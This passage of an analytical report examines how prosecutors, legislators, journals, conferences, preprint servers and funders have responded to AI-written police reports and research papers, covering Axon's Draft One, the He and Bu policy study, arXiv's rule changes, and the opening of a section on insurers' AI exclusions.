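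Other safeguards are optional. One setting inserts absurd sentences into the draft, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer deletes them. Another requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words, though rearranging words counts. These settings test whether the officer read the draft, but not whether the officer compared it with what happened, so an officer who deletes the absurd sentences can still miss a wrong name.

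The default settings also block drafts for felonies and for any incident that ended in an arrest, but a department can lift both limits. The Gilbert police report that Maricopa court commissioner Daniel Fenzel considered in November 2026 described a felony arrest, so the department had presumably lifted them, unless the officer entered the incident as something else.

Until late 2025, Draft One kept a log of who had requested a draft and who had signed the statement, but it did not keep the draft itself, which disappeared when the officer closed the window. EFF quotes an Axon product manager as saying this was by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Prosecutors must hand relevant records to the defence, and a stored draft gives a defence lawyer another document to compare with the officer's testimony.

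### The King County memo, argument by argument

Daniel Clark, a chief deputy in the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office, wrote the September 2024 memo after a few police agencies asked for the office's view of Draft One and ChatGPT. GeekWire published the memo in full.

Clark's first argument was about confidentiality. Federal rules restrict how police share criminal justice information, and he wrote that public chatbots learn from whatever users submit and pass it on. Draft One complied with those rules, so this argument does not apply to it.

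His main objection was that the software made errors. It alone decided which parts of the audio were unintelligible, and it made mistakes "both large and small." An officer reviewing many reports to a deadline would miss the small ones, such as the mention of a colleague who had not been there. Clark gave no error rate, and Axon did not track one. Officers also make mistakes in reports they write themselves, so the objection depends on AI mistakes being more common or harder to notice. Clark gave no evidence that they are more common. They are plausibly harder to notice, since an officer writing from memory is unlikely to invent a colleague at the scene and so would not think to check for one.

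The officer signs the report under penalty of perjury. If a defence lawyer proves at trial that the named colleague was elsewhere, the officer cannot back up a claim that the software made the mistake, because the draft is missing.

Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) and later rulings, prosecutors must give the defence evidence that helps the accused, including evidence that a prosecution witness is not credible. Prosecutors in Washington call this potential impeachment disclosure. An officer with a false report on record could face questions about it in every later trial. Clark warned that without the draft, the officer could not show that the error was an oversight rather than a lie.

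A saved draft would largely address these last two worries, because it could show where the colleague's name came from. It would not fix the error itself, and the officer would still have sworn to something false. The ACLU also objects that reading the AI's account first may contaminate the officer's own memory, a problem no record can solve.

Axon replied that Draft One works strictly from the transcript, that it had calibrated the model to minimise speculation, and that an officer must edit, review and approve every report. But Clark's example was a report that an officer had failed to correct, so a promise of human review does not address it. Under the 2026 guide, each department also decides the minimum amount of editing. EFF found that a bug had let officers bypass the review safeguards at least three times, as Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado.

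### Whether "for now" has ended

Clark's refusal was explicitly temporary, since he wrote that the office would not accept such reports "for now".

In April 2025 the office's spokesperson, Casey McNerthney, told FOX 13 Seattle that the office still needed a human to write every report. A year later, in *Clackamas County District Attorney’s office looks to spend on new AI tools* (Bartholomew, 2026), Clark still thought generative programs like Draft One raised red flags. He did not say outright whether the memo was in force, but nothing he said suggested that the office had relaxed it, so it probably still stands more than two years on.

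The month after the memo, WASPC (2024), the association of Washington's sheriffs and police chiefs, forwarded the office's explanation to its members. In Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025), the prosecutors say local departments were experimenting with AI for scheduling, data sorting or surveillance, but most remained wary of using it for official documents. This is the office's impression, not a count, and officers who were breaking the rule would be unlikely to tell prosecutors.

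Obeying the memo was also cheap. Several departments had asked before buying, so they only had to refrain from a purchase.

### Connecticut's moratorium

Connecticut's prosecutors went further. By March 31, 2026, Chief State's Attorney Patrick Griffin had imposed a statewide moratorium on using AI "to draft, author and/or narrate criminal reports", according to the Connecticut Division of Criminal Justice's *Chief State’s Attorney’s Community Engagement Board Gets Updates on Legislation, AI* (2026). The State Police and the police chiefs' association backed him.

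Griffin named misidentified speakers as one of the biggest risks, because someone could go to prison for something another person said. He also objected that a report rests on what an officer sees, smells and fears as well as hears. He told the Hartford Courant that, with present technology, officers would be "swearing under oath to what a computer believes it heard" (article carried by Government Technology as *Connecticut Pauses AI Use to Create 'Criminal Reports'*).

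Capt. Ryan Maynard of the State Police defended Draft One in the same article. He said that because it uses only the camera's audio, it "is not going to fill in gaps" as consumer chatbots do. Restricting the source should help, but a tool can still invent details. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) describes an experimental tool called ADA that generated a witness statement from an interview. The statement gave a woman average height and brown hair, though nobody in the interview had described her. Faithful use of the audio can also cause errors. In Utah, a body camera picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background of a traffic stop, and the resulting report stated that an officer had turned into a frog.

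The moratorium affected few departments. Louis Fusaro, who heads the police chiefs' association, believed that fewer than five had explored AI report writing. New Haven had bought Draft One and was testing it only on low-priority calls without an arrest.

The moratorium also made moot a more detailed bill that Connecticut's public defenders had proposed. The bill would have required police to label AI-assisted reports, sign every page and keep all drafts. No legislation on the subject advanced in 2026, and the state's police standards council is to study the tools instead. If the moratorium ends without new rules, Connecticut will not have the record-keeping requirements the defenders wanted.

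### Disclosure in Maricopa County

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office was responding to a court's refusal when its liaison to the police, Tom Van Dorn, sent the draft disclosure. Fenzel had already released the drunk-driving suspect, as Grigg (2026) reported in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. After his release, the suspect missed his next court date, according to Henderson (2026) in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*.

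Neither the trooper's note nor Axon's standard acknowledgement, which the Gilbert officer used, described what the software contributed. Van Dorn's wording is meant to fill that gap by limiting AI's role to grammar, organisation, formatting and narrative clarity.

That wording describes a program that tidies up an officer's own text. With Draft One, the software writes first, choosing which parts of a conversation to include, and the officer then corrects the draft. An officer who put the Maricopa wording under a Draft One report would arguably be making a false statement about how the report was written, which is close to the danger Clark wanted to spare officers in Seattle. A judge who wants to know how much the AI contributed would learn more from the original draft, if the department had saved it.

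Raul Garcia, who represents the Arizona Department of Public Safety, the trooper's employer, told ABC News that troopers must check each draft against body-camera footage and correct errors, and that a supervisor reviews the report before it becomes official. Fenzel could not see any evidence of these checks in the report.

### Prosecutors who accept AI, or buy it

Many prosecutors have not refused AI-written police reports, and some have instead given advice that leaves departments free to buy the software. The Santa Clara County District Attorney in California suggested that police add a disclosure to each report written with Draft One, according to EFF. In Michigan, where a small but growing number of departments use AI for reports, the prosecutor for Wayne County, which includes Detroit, advised them to "be cautious" (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*).

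Some prosecutors are becoming Axon's customers. In April 2026 the district attorney of Clackamas County, Oregon, sought a 10-year, $2 million contract for Axon's Justice Premier Plus, a package that transcribes footage and summarises evidence for legal teams. The King County office was considering the same package.

Clark told Bartholomew that he was comfortable with software that searches footage for a red jacket or jail calls for the word "gun", because a person can return to the recording and find that the caller said "gum". He was much less comfortable with software that recommends charges or drafts an opening argument, and his office has banned its prosecutors from using generative AI such as ChatGPT. This distinction is closer to a reliability test than his memo was, because it depends on whether a person can trace the output to its source. Draft One would do better on that test than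 a chatbot because the recording exists, but an officer in a hurry may not go back to it.

### What the studies found

Draft One's main selling point is that it saves time. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took an average of eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without, according to KQED. That is a 65% reduction, but Axon advertises a testimonial from the same department claiming 82%, as Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports. Axon told Proof News that Draft One had saved officers 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year, or 22 minutes per report. That is almost as long as a report took without AI in Fort Collins, so either reports elsewhere take much longer or the estimate is too high.

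The only randomised trial of Draft One, *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), found that officers with the tool wrote reports no faster than officers without it. The preregistered trial studied 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. Matthew Barter, a co-author and Manchester police lieutenant, thinks that checking and correcting the drafts used up the time saved, and that officers still had to enter the data that AI could not. Officers nevertheless felt more efficient, which Barter attributes to the lighter mental effort. If he is right, the savings that officers report in surveys are weak evidence of time saved.

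The trial covered one department and an early version of the product, so it cannot rule out savings today. Other evidence also casts doubt on them. Anchorage police tried Draft One free for 90 days and found that reviewing the drafts cut into the time saved, according to Alaska Public Media's *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* (2024). A 2025 study by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, which the ACLU mentions, found that a different AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

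In a newer experiment on report quality, Ian Adams and colleagues had 92 senior officers, with an average of about 22 years' experience in approving reports, review 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of them written with Draft One. The officers did no better than chance at telling which reports involved AI. They rated the two kinds about equally overall but rated the AI reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th.

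That accuracy result is only suggestive. Its p-value was 0.038, but the experiment compared five or six qualities at once. If AI made no difference and the ratings were independent, at least one quality would have a p-value that low by chance about one time in five. All the ratings leaned against AI, which gives the result some support, but they came from the same reviewers and so aren't independent evidence. The reviewers also judged how accurate a report seemed, rather than counting its errors against the footage.

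It matters more to prosecutors that experienced supervisors could not recognise AI reports and approved them at the same rate as other reports. The King County office therefore could not enforce its rule by reading what police send. If the AI reports were less accurate, supervisors' approval did not filter them out.

Nobody has published an error rate for Draft One. Fair and Just Prosecution, a network of reform-minded prosecutors, complained in 2025 that without public test results neither defence lawyers nor police could assess the tool. Axon cites its own studies of quality and bias. Measuring the error rate properly would mean checking random samples of drafts, final reports and reports written without the tool against the video recordings, which already exist.

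### What made Axon keep the drafts

Clark had told Axon about the missing drafts before he wrote the memo, but Axon had not fixed the problem. Draft One still discarded drafts in the summer of 2025. One of Axon's directors defended this by comparing Draft One to a word processor, on the grounds that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF answered that Draft One, unlike a word processor, adds a second author because it writes the first version of the report.

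California's Senate Bill 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 10, 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. Police reports written with AI must carry a disclosure on every page, according to Police1. The officer must sign to verify the report's accuracy, and the department must record who used the AI and which footage it drew on. The department must also keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report.

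The law also provides that the first draft is not an officer's statement, according to a summary in the legislative database ETO AGORA. That makes it harder for a defence lawyer to argue that an officer changed their story when the draft and report differ, and it removes part of the problem that Axon gave as its reason for deleting drafts.

EFF pointed out that Draft One as it stood would leave Californian officers to save the drafts themselves. Axon scheduled a draft-retention feature for December 2025, about 15 months after the memo and two months after Newsom signed the statute. In its guide, Axon attributes the feature to new legislation that requires police to keep original drafts. The timing and Axon's explanation suggest that the statute prompted the feature. The memo may have helped indirectly, since campaigners quoted it when they argued for stricter rules, but there is no direct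 evidence that it influenced California's legislators.

The feature is available to police across the United States, so California's law gave departments elsewhere an option they had lacked. It is off by default, however, and it leaves gaps:

- It saves only the AI's original version, not the officer's successive edits, though anyone can compare the original with the final report.
- Draft One does not store what the officer typed or dictated before the draft, only the fact that they did so.
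- A department can set drafts to delete automatically along with the recordings they came from.

The missing notes matter most because an officer can now generate a draft from dictation alone, without a recording. If such a draft names an absent colleague, no one can tell from the saved copy whether the officer or the software introduced the name, which Clark wanted to be able to establish.

Utah required disclosure before California did, according to The Good Men Project, although some coverage called California the first. A vendor has much less to do under a disclosure requirement, because a department can add a sentence to its own reports. Axon built a feature that inserts this sentence automatically. The district attorney had already suggested disclosure when police in Campbell, in Santa Clara County, began using Draft One, but Axon's engineers had not finished the feature. Requests from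 prosecutors may have encouraged this smaller change. Users can still delete the automatic text before they submit the report, but the log records that they used Draft One.

### Use inside and outside the refusing areas

If refusals reduced the use of Draft One, police should use it less where prosecutors refuse AI-written reports than elsewhere. No count of departments exists to test this, so individual cases allow only a rough comparison. Some departments cannot list their own AI-assisted reports. Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that its reports were not searchable, while the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida, which requires a disclosure, found more than 3,000 by searching for the words "draft one".

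| Place | Prosecutors' position | Police use of AI for reports |
|---|---|---|
| King County, Washington | Refusal since September 2024 | Most departments wary, April 2025 |
| Connecticut | Moratorium by March 2026 | Fewer than five departments had explored it |
| Anchorage, Alaska | No refusal reported | Dropped after a 90-day trial in 2024 |
| Kennewick, Washington | No refusal reported | Bought but not switched on |
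| Clackamas County, Oregon | Seeking Axon's AI for their own office | Sheriff has access but was not using it, April 2026 |
| Gilbert, Arizona | Draft disclosure since November 2026 | In use since autumn 2025 |
| Palm Beach County, Florida | No refusal reported | More than 3,000 reports, December 2024 to March 2025 |

The heavy users are all in places without a refusal, as one would expect if refusals work. But several departments under no refusal also held back, for other reasons. Anchorage found that AI reports saved no time, and Kennewick's police were still deciding whether they were suitable for arrests. In Pima County, Arizona, the deputies' union helped defeat a $45 million AI contract partly because it wanted the money for staff. *Will MPD use generative artificial intelligence?* (Blake, 2026) reports that Milwaukee's police had rules for generative AI in September 2026 but were not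 using it. Some King County departments would probably have avoided AI reports even without the memo. The memo may also have influenced Kennewick, since the state association had circulated it.

Elsewhere the technology has kept spreading. EFF attributes this to bundling, because Axon is the largest American supplier of body cameras and can add Draft One to contracts that departments already need. In October 2026, understaffed Michigan departments were still considering Draft One, attracted by Axon's claim that it halves writing time (Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports*, 2026). Axon took $750 million in bookings for its wider AI plan in 2025, about a tenth of its total bookings.

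The refusals cover a small part of that market. King County has about 2.3 million people and Connecticut about 3.7 million, together less than 2% of the US population. California has around 12%, and its law, SB 524, made the unmodified product difficult for any police in the state to use. The refusals seem to have limited local use, while the documented change to the product came after the statute. The law puts most of its duties on police departments, so it pressured Axon through its customers, as a prosecutor's refusal would, but through many more of them at once.

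Bundling further weakens a prosecutor's refusal to accept AI-written reports, because Axon still makes the sale when a department complies. Kennewick's new contract for cameras and Tasers would have cost about the same without the AI features, so the city is paying for them while they stay switched off.

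## Journals and AI-written papers

Journals have less power over authors than prosecutors have over police, because a rejected author can try another journal. A journal's power comes from the conditions authors accept when they submit and from scientists' need to publish to advance their careers.

A journal can apply its conditions at four points. At submission, authors fill in a form with declarations such as who paid for the work and, increasingly, whether they used AI. During screening, an editor can reject the paper without consulting anyone else, which academics call a *desk rejection*. In peer review, unpaid experts judge the content. After publication, the journal can retract the paper, which usually stays online with a notice that readers should not rely on it.

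An editor can reject a paper in minutes, but a retraction normally follows an investigation in which the authors may defend themselves, and other scientists can keep citing the paper in the meantime. Most journals apply their AI rules at submission, when the rules take the least work to enforce but depend most on the authors' honesty.

Some papers with fabricated references get past journals' checks. The Next Web describes an audit, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, of 126 million references in 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Journals could catch these papers by looking up each reference, as courts do to catch invented cases.

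### What the rules forbid

Journals have five separate rules about AI, and a paper can satisfy one while breaking another.

The most widespread rule is that an AI tool cannot be an author. *Journal AI Policies in 2026* (2026), by Manusights, a company that sells services to authors, reviews 49 policies covering 100 journals. Of these policies, 45 rule out AI authors and none allows them. The usual reason is that a program cannot take responsibility for the work. The rule doesn't limit how much the AI writes, so a scientist could have a chatbot draft every sentence and still comply with it by not listing the chatbot as an author.

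Few journals apply a true origin test by banning AI text. The *Annals of Mathematics* "does not consider papers generated using AI products". Most journals accept AI text if the authors declare it. Manusights found that 44 of the 49 policies it reviewed require disclosure, most often in the methods section or the acknowledgments.

Images have their own rule because in many fields they are the evidence. *Nature* announced in June 2023 that it would not publish images or video made with generative AI, with narrow exceptions. The last rule restricts the journal's reviewers, because submitted manuscripts are confidential and pasting one into a public chatbot passes it to another company.

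Two organisations have shaped most of these policies. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations that many medical journals follow, and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises editors and publishers on misconduct. Both issued guidance on AI in 2023. In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI that requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit, according to Journal Metrics. Failure to disclose may count as scientific misconduct, according to the comparison of journal rules in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025). The table below draws on that comparison, on Manusights and on the University of Göttingen's *AI Disclosure Policies by Major Journals*.

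| | AI as author | AI help with text | AI use by peer reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* | No | Allowed if declared, with details that depend on the use | No part of a manuscript may go into an AI tool |
| *Nature* | No | Allowed if authors name the tool and describe its role | No |
| JAMA Network | No | Allowed if declared | Allowed if the manuscript stays confidential |
| ICMJE | No | Allowed if declared at submission | Allowed if the manuscript stays confidential |
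| COPE | No | Allowed if declared | Allowed if declared |

The five agree on authors and text but not on reviewers, and they leave open how much AI help an author has to declare. Wiley, a large publisher, requires disclosure when AI "substantially edits, develops, or translates" any part of a manuscript but exempts basic spelling and grammar help. *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a record of a panel of statistics editors, reports that the *Annals of Statistics* had no AI policy and relied on its general standards. The editors all wanted a human to be accountable. If a journal asks only for transparency, authors still don't know whether to keep their prompts or report AI help with code and proofs.

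### *Science*'s ban and its reversal

*Science* initially had the strictest AI rule of any leading journal. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, the journal's editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, wrote that authors could not use text, figures, images or graphics from ChatGPT or any other AI tool.

The ban lasted less than a year. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* quotes Thorp and the executive editor, Valda Vinson, as saying that they "initially took a very restrictive stance" while they watched how scientists responded. They attributed the new policy partly to changes that other organisations had made. They did not say that the ban had failed, and nobody seems to have measured whether it worked. Competition for the best papers may also have mattered, since it gives a journal little reason to stay much stricter than its rivals.

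The current rule depends on how authors use AI. Authors must declare AI drafting, translation or editing of data visualisations in the acknowledgments, according to Manusights, and they are responsible for accuracy, plagiarism, missing citations and any bias the tool introduces.

Guides for authors can describe rules that journals have already dropped. Kennesaw State University's *AI Disclosure Requirements in Research and Publishing* tells researchers that *Science* completely bans AI-generated text. The guide refers to federal guidance from December 2023, so it was written after the ban ended.

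### The Peking University study

The largest test of journal policies comes from He and Bu of Peking University, published in PNAS in February 2026. They collected the policies on authors' use of AI from 5,114 journals in the top quarter of their fields in a standard citation ranking. One language model sorted the policies, a second checked the result, and people settled the disagreements. In January 2025 the journals divided as follows.

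| Policy on AI in authors' writing | Journals |
|---|---|
| Disclosure required | 3,556 |
| No policy found | 1,529 |
| Ban | 27 |
| Allowed, with no duty to disclose | 2 |

About 70% had a policy, and nearly all of them asked for disclosure. By October 2025 almost 800 more journals required disclosure. One of the two permissive journals, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, said its office could not screen for AI tools consistently.

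He and Bu then estimated how much AI text appeared in the abstracts of 5,235,012 papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. Their method treats a large group of abstracts as a mixture of human and AI writing and looks at how often each adjective occurs:

observed rate = (1 − α) × human rate + α × AI rate

Here α is the AI share of the mixture. Suppose that "pivotal" appears in 1% of human abstracts, 9% of AI-written ones and 2.6% of those published in some month. Then α is (2.6 − 1) / (9 − 1), or 20%. The real method finds the α that best fits all the adjectives at once. It estimates the AI share for a group of papers and cannot identify any single paper as AI-written.

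From 2023 the AI share rose steeply and almost in parallel at journals with and without a policy. Average monthly growth, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.042 at journals with a policy and 0.059 at journals without one, a difference well within chance (p = 0.72). Growth was fastest in the physical sciences, in journals that publish mostly open-access papers and among authors in non-English-speaking countries.

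He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found the 76 declarations mentioned earlier. The share of papers with a declaration rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. They estimated that, by then, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that declared it.

### What the study can and cannot show

The paper's title states that journals' policies "fail to curb" AI writing. The evidence supports a narrower claim, mainly because 3,556 of the 3,585 policies allow authors to use AI if they disclose it. Such a rule gives authors no reason to stop, and might even reassure those who had been unsure whether AI was acceptable.

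The journals also chose their own policies. If editors who received the most AI text were the quickest to write a rule, the rule could have slowed AI writing at their journals but only brought it down to the level of the rest. He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so they could not compare the same journal before and after. Many papers in the "policy" group probably date from before the policy, and publication takes months, which delays any effect. Some journals in the comparison group may also have been covered by their publisher's AI rules despite having no AI page of their own. These problems would all tend to hide a real effect.

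The statistical test is also small, despite the millions of papers. It compares monthly growth rates, and the published statistics are consistent with only about 30 rates per group. Compounded over 29 months, the average rates would multiply the AI share by about 3.4 at journals with a policy and by about 5.5 at the others. Much of that gap probably comes from tiny, uncertain starting shares, since the curves look parallel and the gap changes direction between subgroups. But a test this noisy could miss a modest effect.

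The estimates depend on word patterns, which cannot distinguish a sentence AI polished from one it wrote. He and Bu acknowledge this limitation, which matters because most journals permit polishing. They checked their figures in three other ways. Two also counted words, so their close agreement with the main estimate is unsurprising. The third, the detector ZeroGPT, agreed less well. All the word counts would miss AI text if its author deleted words such as "delve" and "pivotal".

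Finally, the study covers only English-language papers in top-quartile journals. Weaker journals, where editors may check less, could look quite different.

The low number of declarations is more reliable, but it is probably also an undercount. The 76 includes only declarations in a paper's methods or acknowledgments, and some journals collect them in a cover letter or submission form. Two-thirds of the full texts came from journals that publish more than three-quarters of their papers open access, compared with about a quarter of all papers in the dataset. The rise to 0.43% is based on fewer than 20 papers.

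Medical journals that ask about AI use at submission get more disclosures. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters in which between 3.3% and 5.7% of authors declared AI use when they submitted to JAMA Network or BMJ journals. That is more than 30 times the rate in He and Bu's sample, though the periods and fields also differ. A direct question on a form apparently prompts declarations that a general instruction does not. Even these figures probably understate AI use.

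*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) comes closer to He and Bu's result. It classified 195 of 7,251 medical articles as containing AI text, only six of which disclosed it. Some of the 195 may be false alarms, since a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles would produce about 70. Nine other articles declared AI use that the detector missed, presumably because the use was light.

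### What is known about outright bans

Only 27 of the 5,114 journals banned AI text, too few for He and Bu to test separately. Nobody seems to have shown whether a journal's ban reduced AI writing. The nearest evidence comes from machine-learning conferences, which serve the same role as journals in that field.

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view, to be substantially human-written. It ran the 969 submissions through the detector Pangram, which scores a paper by the share of its passages that look AI-generated. Pangram gave 273 papers (28%) a score of 100%, which means substantial AI use throughout the paper, not that AI wrote every word. The organisers found the number surprisingly high. Without a similar track that allowed AI, nobody can say how many such papers the rule deterred, but it clearly did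 not deter them all.

The best-designed study concerns reviewers. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, had two policies for its 2026 reviewers, one prohibiting all use of language models and one allowing limited help. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports an experiment that randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to the policies. He and Bu's data have no such random assignment. The policy had almost no effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or which papers were accepted, but reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer.

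In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one use that it did not allow. Only 1,486 people answered, and rule-breakers may have been less willing to reply. The similar scores could mean that AI help makes little difference to a reviewer's judgement, but they could also partly reflect AI use by reviewers under the ban.

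### Conferences that reject papers over AI use

ICML rejected papers submitted by some of its reviewers as punishment for breaking its rules on LLM use in reviews. Many machine-learning conferences require authors to review other people's submissions, and ICML calls these authors reciprocal reviewers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that the organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because of violations by 398 reciprocal reviewers.

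Losing an ICML paper is a far heavier penalty for a researcher than a typical court fine is for a lawyer, but the chance of being caught looks modest. The 398 are about 2% of more than 17,000 reviewers. Even if only a quarter of reviewers had worked under the ban, and all 398 had been among them, they would make up about 9% of that group, compared with the 22.5% who confessed in the survey. The count leaves out reviewers who had no paper to lose.

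ICLR, a third machine-learning conference, announced that it would desk-reject papers that involved extensive, undisclosed use of a language model. It desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 4% (ICLR, 2026), but that total covers every kind of procedural and content violation, so the number due to AI must be smaller.

Some reviewers have begun signing the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, which commits them to decline any paper whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. They concede that AI prose is an imperfect sign of how much thought the authors put in, and they want conferences and journals to find a better one. They argue that reviewers work unpaid, normally on the assumption that the authors chose each claim and would defend it, and that AI prose weakens that assumption.

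### arXiv and SocArXiv

arXiv is a server where scientists post *preprints*, papers that have usually not been through peer review. It accepts AI as a tool if authors disclose it and the work meets its standards. Its volunteer moderators can no longer keep up. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and those in computer science have grown sixfold, as Gault (2026) reports. September's submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Within a year the server tightened its rules four times.

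| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | The computer science section takes review articles and position papers only after peer review elsewhere |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an established one, and an academic email address alone is no longer enough |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked AI output face a one-year suspension |
| October 2026 | Each person may submit two papers a month and have three active at once |

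Only the suspension depends on finding AI output in the paper. The other three rules depend on the type of paper, who vouches for the author and how many papers the author has sent, all of which moderators can see at once. Moderators applying these rules don't have to judge where a text came from, but the rules also apply to people who wrote every word themselves.

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) tested the reasoning behind arXiv's rule on review articles. Reviews contained a higher proportion of AI text than other papers. But there are so many more non-review papers that they make up most of the AI-written ones, so the rule saves moderators little work. The paper also considers a more charitable reading, that arXiv was targeting the kind of paper that is easiest to produce with AI.

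arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" to suspend an author, its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told the CERN Courier (2026). Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist, or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the one-year suspension, some authors must get work through peer review elsewhere, typically three times, before arXiv will freely accept their papers again. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, but it lets a collaboration of thousands find and punish the person at fault.

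In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, the research-integrity campaigner Anna Abalkina welcomed the rule because science has "a lot of rules but not so many enforcement mechanisms". The rule cannot stop AI writing, because an author who reads the draft and deletes leftover AI text avoids the ban, but it can make people check their papers, as the threat of sanctions does for legal briefs. Sigurðsson said that rejections had risen and that the number of papers held for review had risen even faster, but he gave no figures. He added that screening tools soon stop being useful because AI changes and users adapt.

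arXiv's October cap of two submissions a month per author is too new to judge. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called it a stopgap while arXiv works out how many papers an author with AI tools can reasonably produce. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, about 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap affects only the most prolific authors, so it may save moderators a good deal of time without reducing the total. Submissions could also have risen more without it.

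SocArXiv, a smaller server for the social sciences, went further. For about three months from November 2025, it turned away most papers about AI, whoever had written them. Its director, Philip Cohen, said the pause was meant to relieve moderators and give the server time to write a policy. That policy, which Cohen (2026) announced in March, relies on moderators' own judgement. Cohen wrote that SocArXiv would not defer to automated systems or enter "a technological arms race", and that it did not promise perfect consistency. A small server can work this way, but it would be much harder for one that receives 40,000 papers a month.

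### Funders

Research funders face the same problem with grant applications. The US National Institutes of Health announced in July 2025 that it would not consider applications that AI had substantially developed, and that it would limit each lead researcher to six applications a year. Like other rules about a text's origin, the first is hard to enforce because it requires proof of how an application was written, while the second, like arXiv's cap, only requires counting applications.

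Other American funders have been less strict. The National Science Foundation encourages applicants to disclose AI use and bars its reviewers from using unapproved AI tools, according to Kennesaw State University. The Defense Department had no specific disclosure requirement for research.

### Responsibility, and the critics

Defenders of disclosure rules reply that the rules were meant to keep a person responsible for every sentence, not to reduce AI use. He and Bu partly accept this. They write that preventing AI use is neither practical nor necessary, and that policies may be guiding some researchers towards openness. Bu told Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, that researchers are "voting with their keyboards" because the tools help them with language barriers.

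This is a good answer to the finding that AI text grew equally fast with and without a policy. It is a weaker answer to the 76 declarations, because authors can be held responsible without declaring anything. The *Journal of the Association of Environmental and Resource Economists* holds authors responsible for every error, including those that AI introduces, and makes disclosure optional. A declaration has to serve some other purpose, such as helping editors and readers see where to check more closely, and it can't do that if almost nobody makes one.

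Authors may stay silent about using AI because they fear how reviewers will react. That fear could become more or less justified as conferences hand some reviewing to AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers did not penalize authors for disclosing ordinary AI assistance. Some marked a paper down when it disclosed that an AI agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all did so when it disclosed that AI had done everything. An author who used AI only to polish the prose would therefore lose nothing by telling such a reviewer. A conference that wants to know about fully automated papers, however, is relying on disclosure from the authors who have the most to lose by it.

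Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, told Bradford that he would not call a failure to disclose AI use a "cautious approach", as He and Bu do. "I would describe it as a lie," he said, and he compared it to hiding a conflict of interest. He also blames publishers for ambiguous rules, such as exemptions for "light editing" that nobody can define. Wiley's line between substantial editing and basic grammar help is ambiguous in the same way. Requiring authors to declare all AI use would remove the ambiguity, but if most papers carried the same sentence about grammar software, the declaration would no longer help editors decide which papers to examine.

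Glynn also wants publishers to retract papers more promptly when they show clear improper AI use. This would penalize the cases with the strongest evidence, as arXiv does with invented references. It would not affect a well-checked paper whose authors didn't disclose using a chatbot, and journals would have to spend staff time on old papers that currently require none.

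## Insurers and AI exclusions

An insurer with an AI exclusion refuses to cover the loss that an AI output may cause, perhaps a year before the output exists. A journal editor sees an AI-written paper before rejecting it, but an insurer usually sees nothing that its customer's AI has written until somebody sues over it. The insured firm can go on using AI and publish whatever the AI writes, but it has agreed to pay for any damage itself.

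### What an ordinary policy covers

Most American businesses rely on *commercial general liability* insurance, or CGL, for claims by people outside the firm. Coverage A pays for bodily injury or property damage, such as when a customer slips on a wet floor. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", a fixed list of wrongs that includes defamation, invasion of privacy and copying another firm's slogan in an advertisement. The insurer normally has to defend the lawsuit too, which in a small case can cost more than the settlement.

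Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers bad professional work, directors and officers (D&O) insurance covers claims against management, and cyber insurance covers hacking and data breaches.

Insurers drafted most of these policies without AI in mind. If a company's chatbot defames a competitor, and its policy covers defamation without mentioning AI, the insurer probably has to pay. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it to the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when ordinary policies turned out to cover hacking losses that insurers had not priced. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* lists other AI losses that existing policies may cover, including accidents involving self-driving vehicles and discrimination by hiring software.

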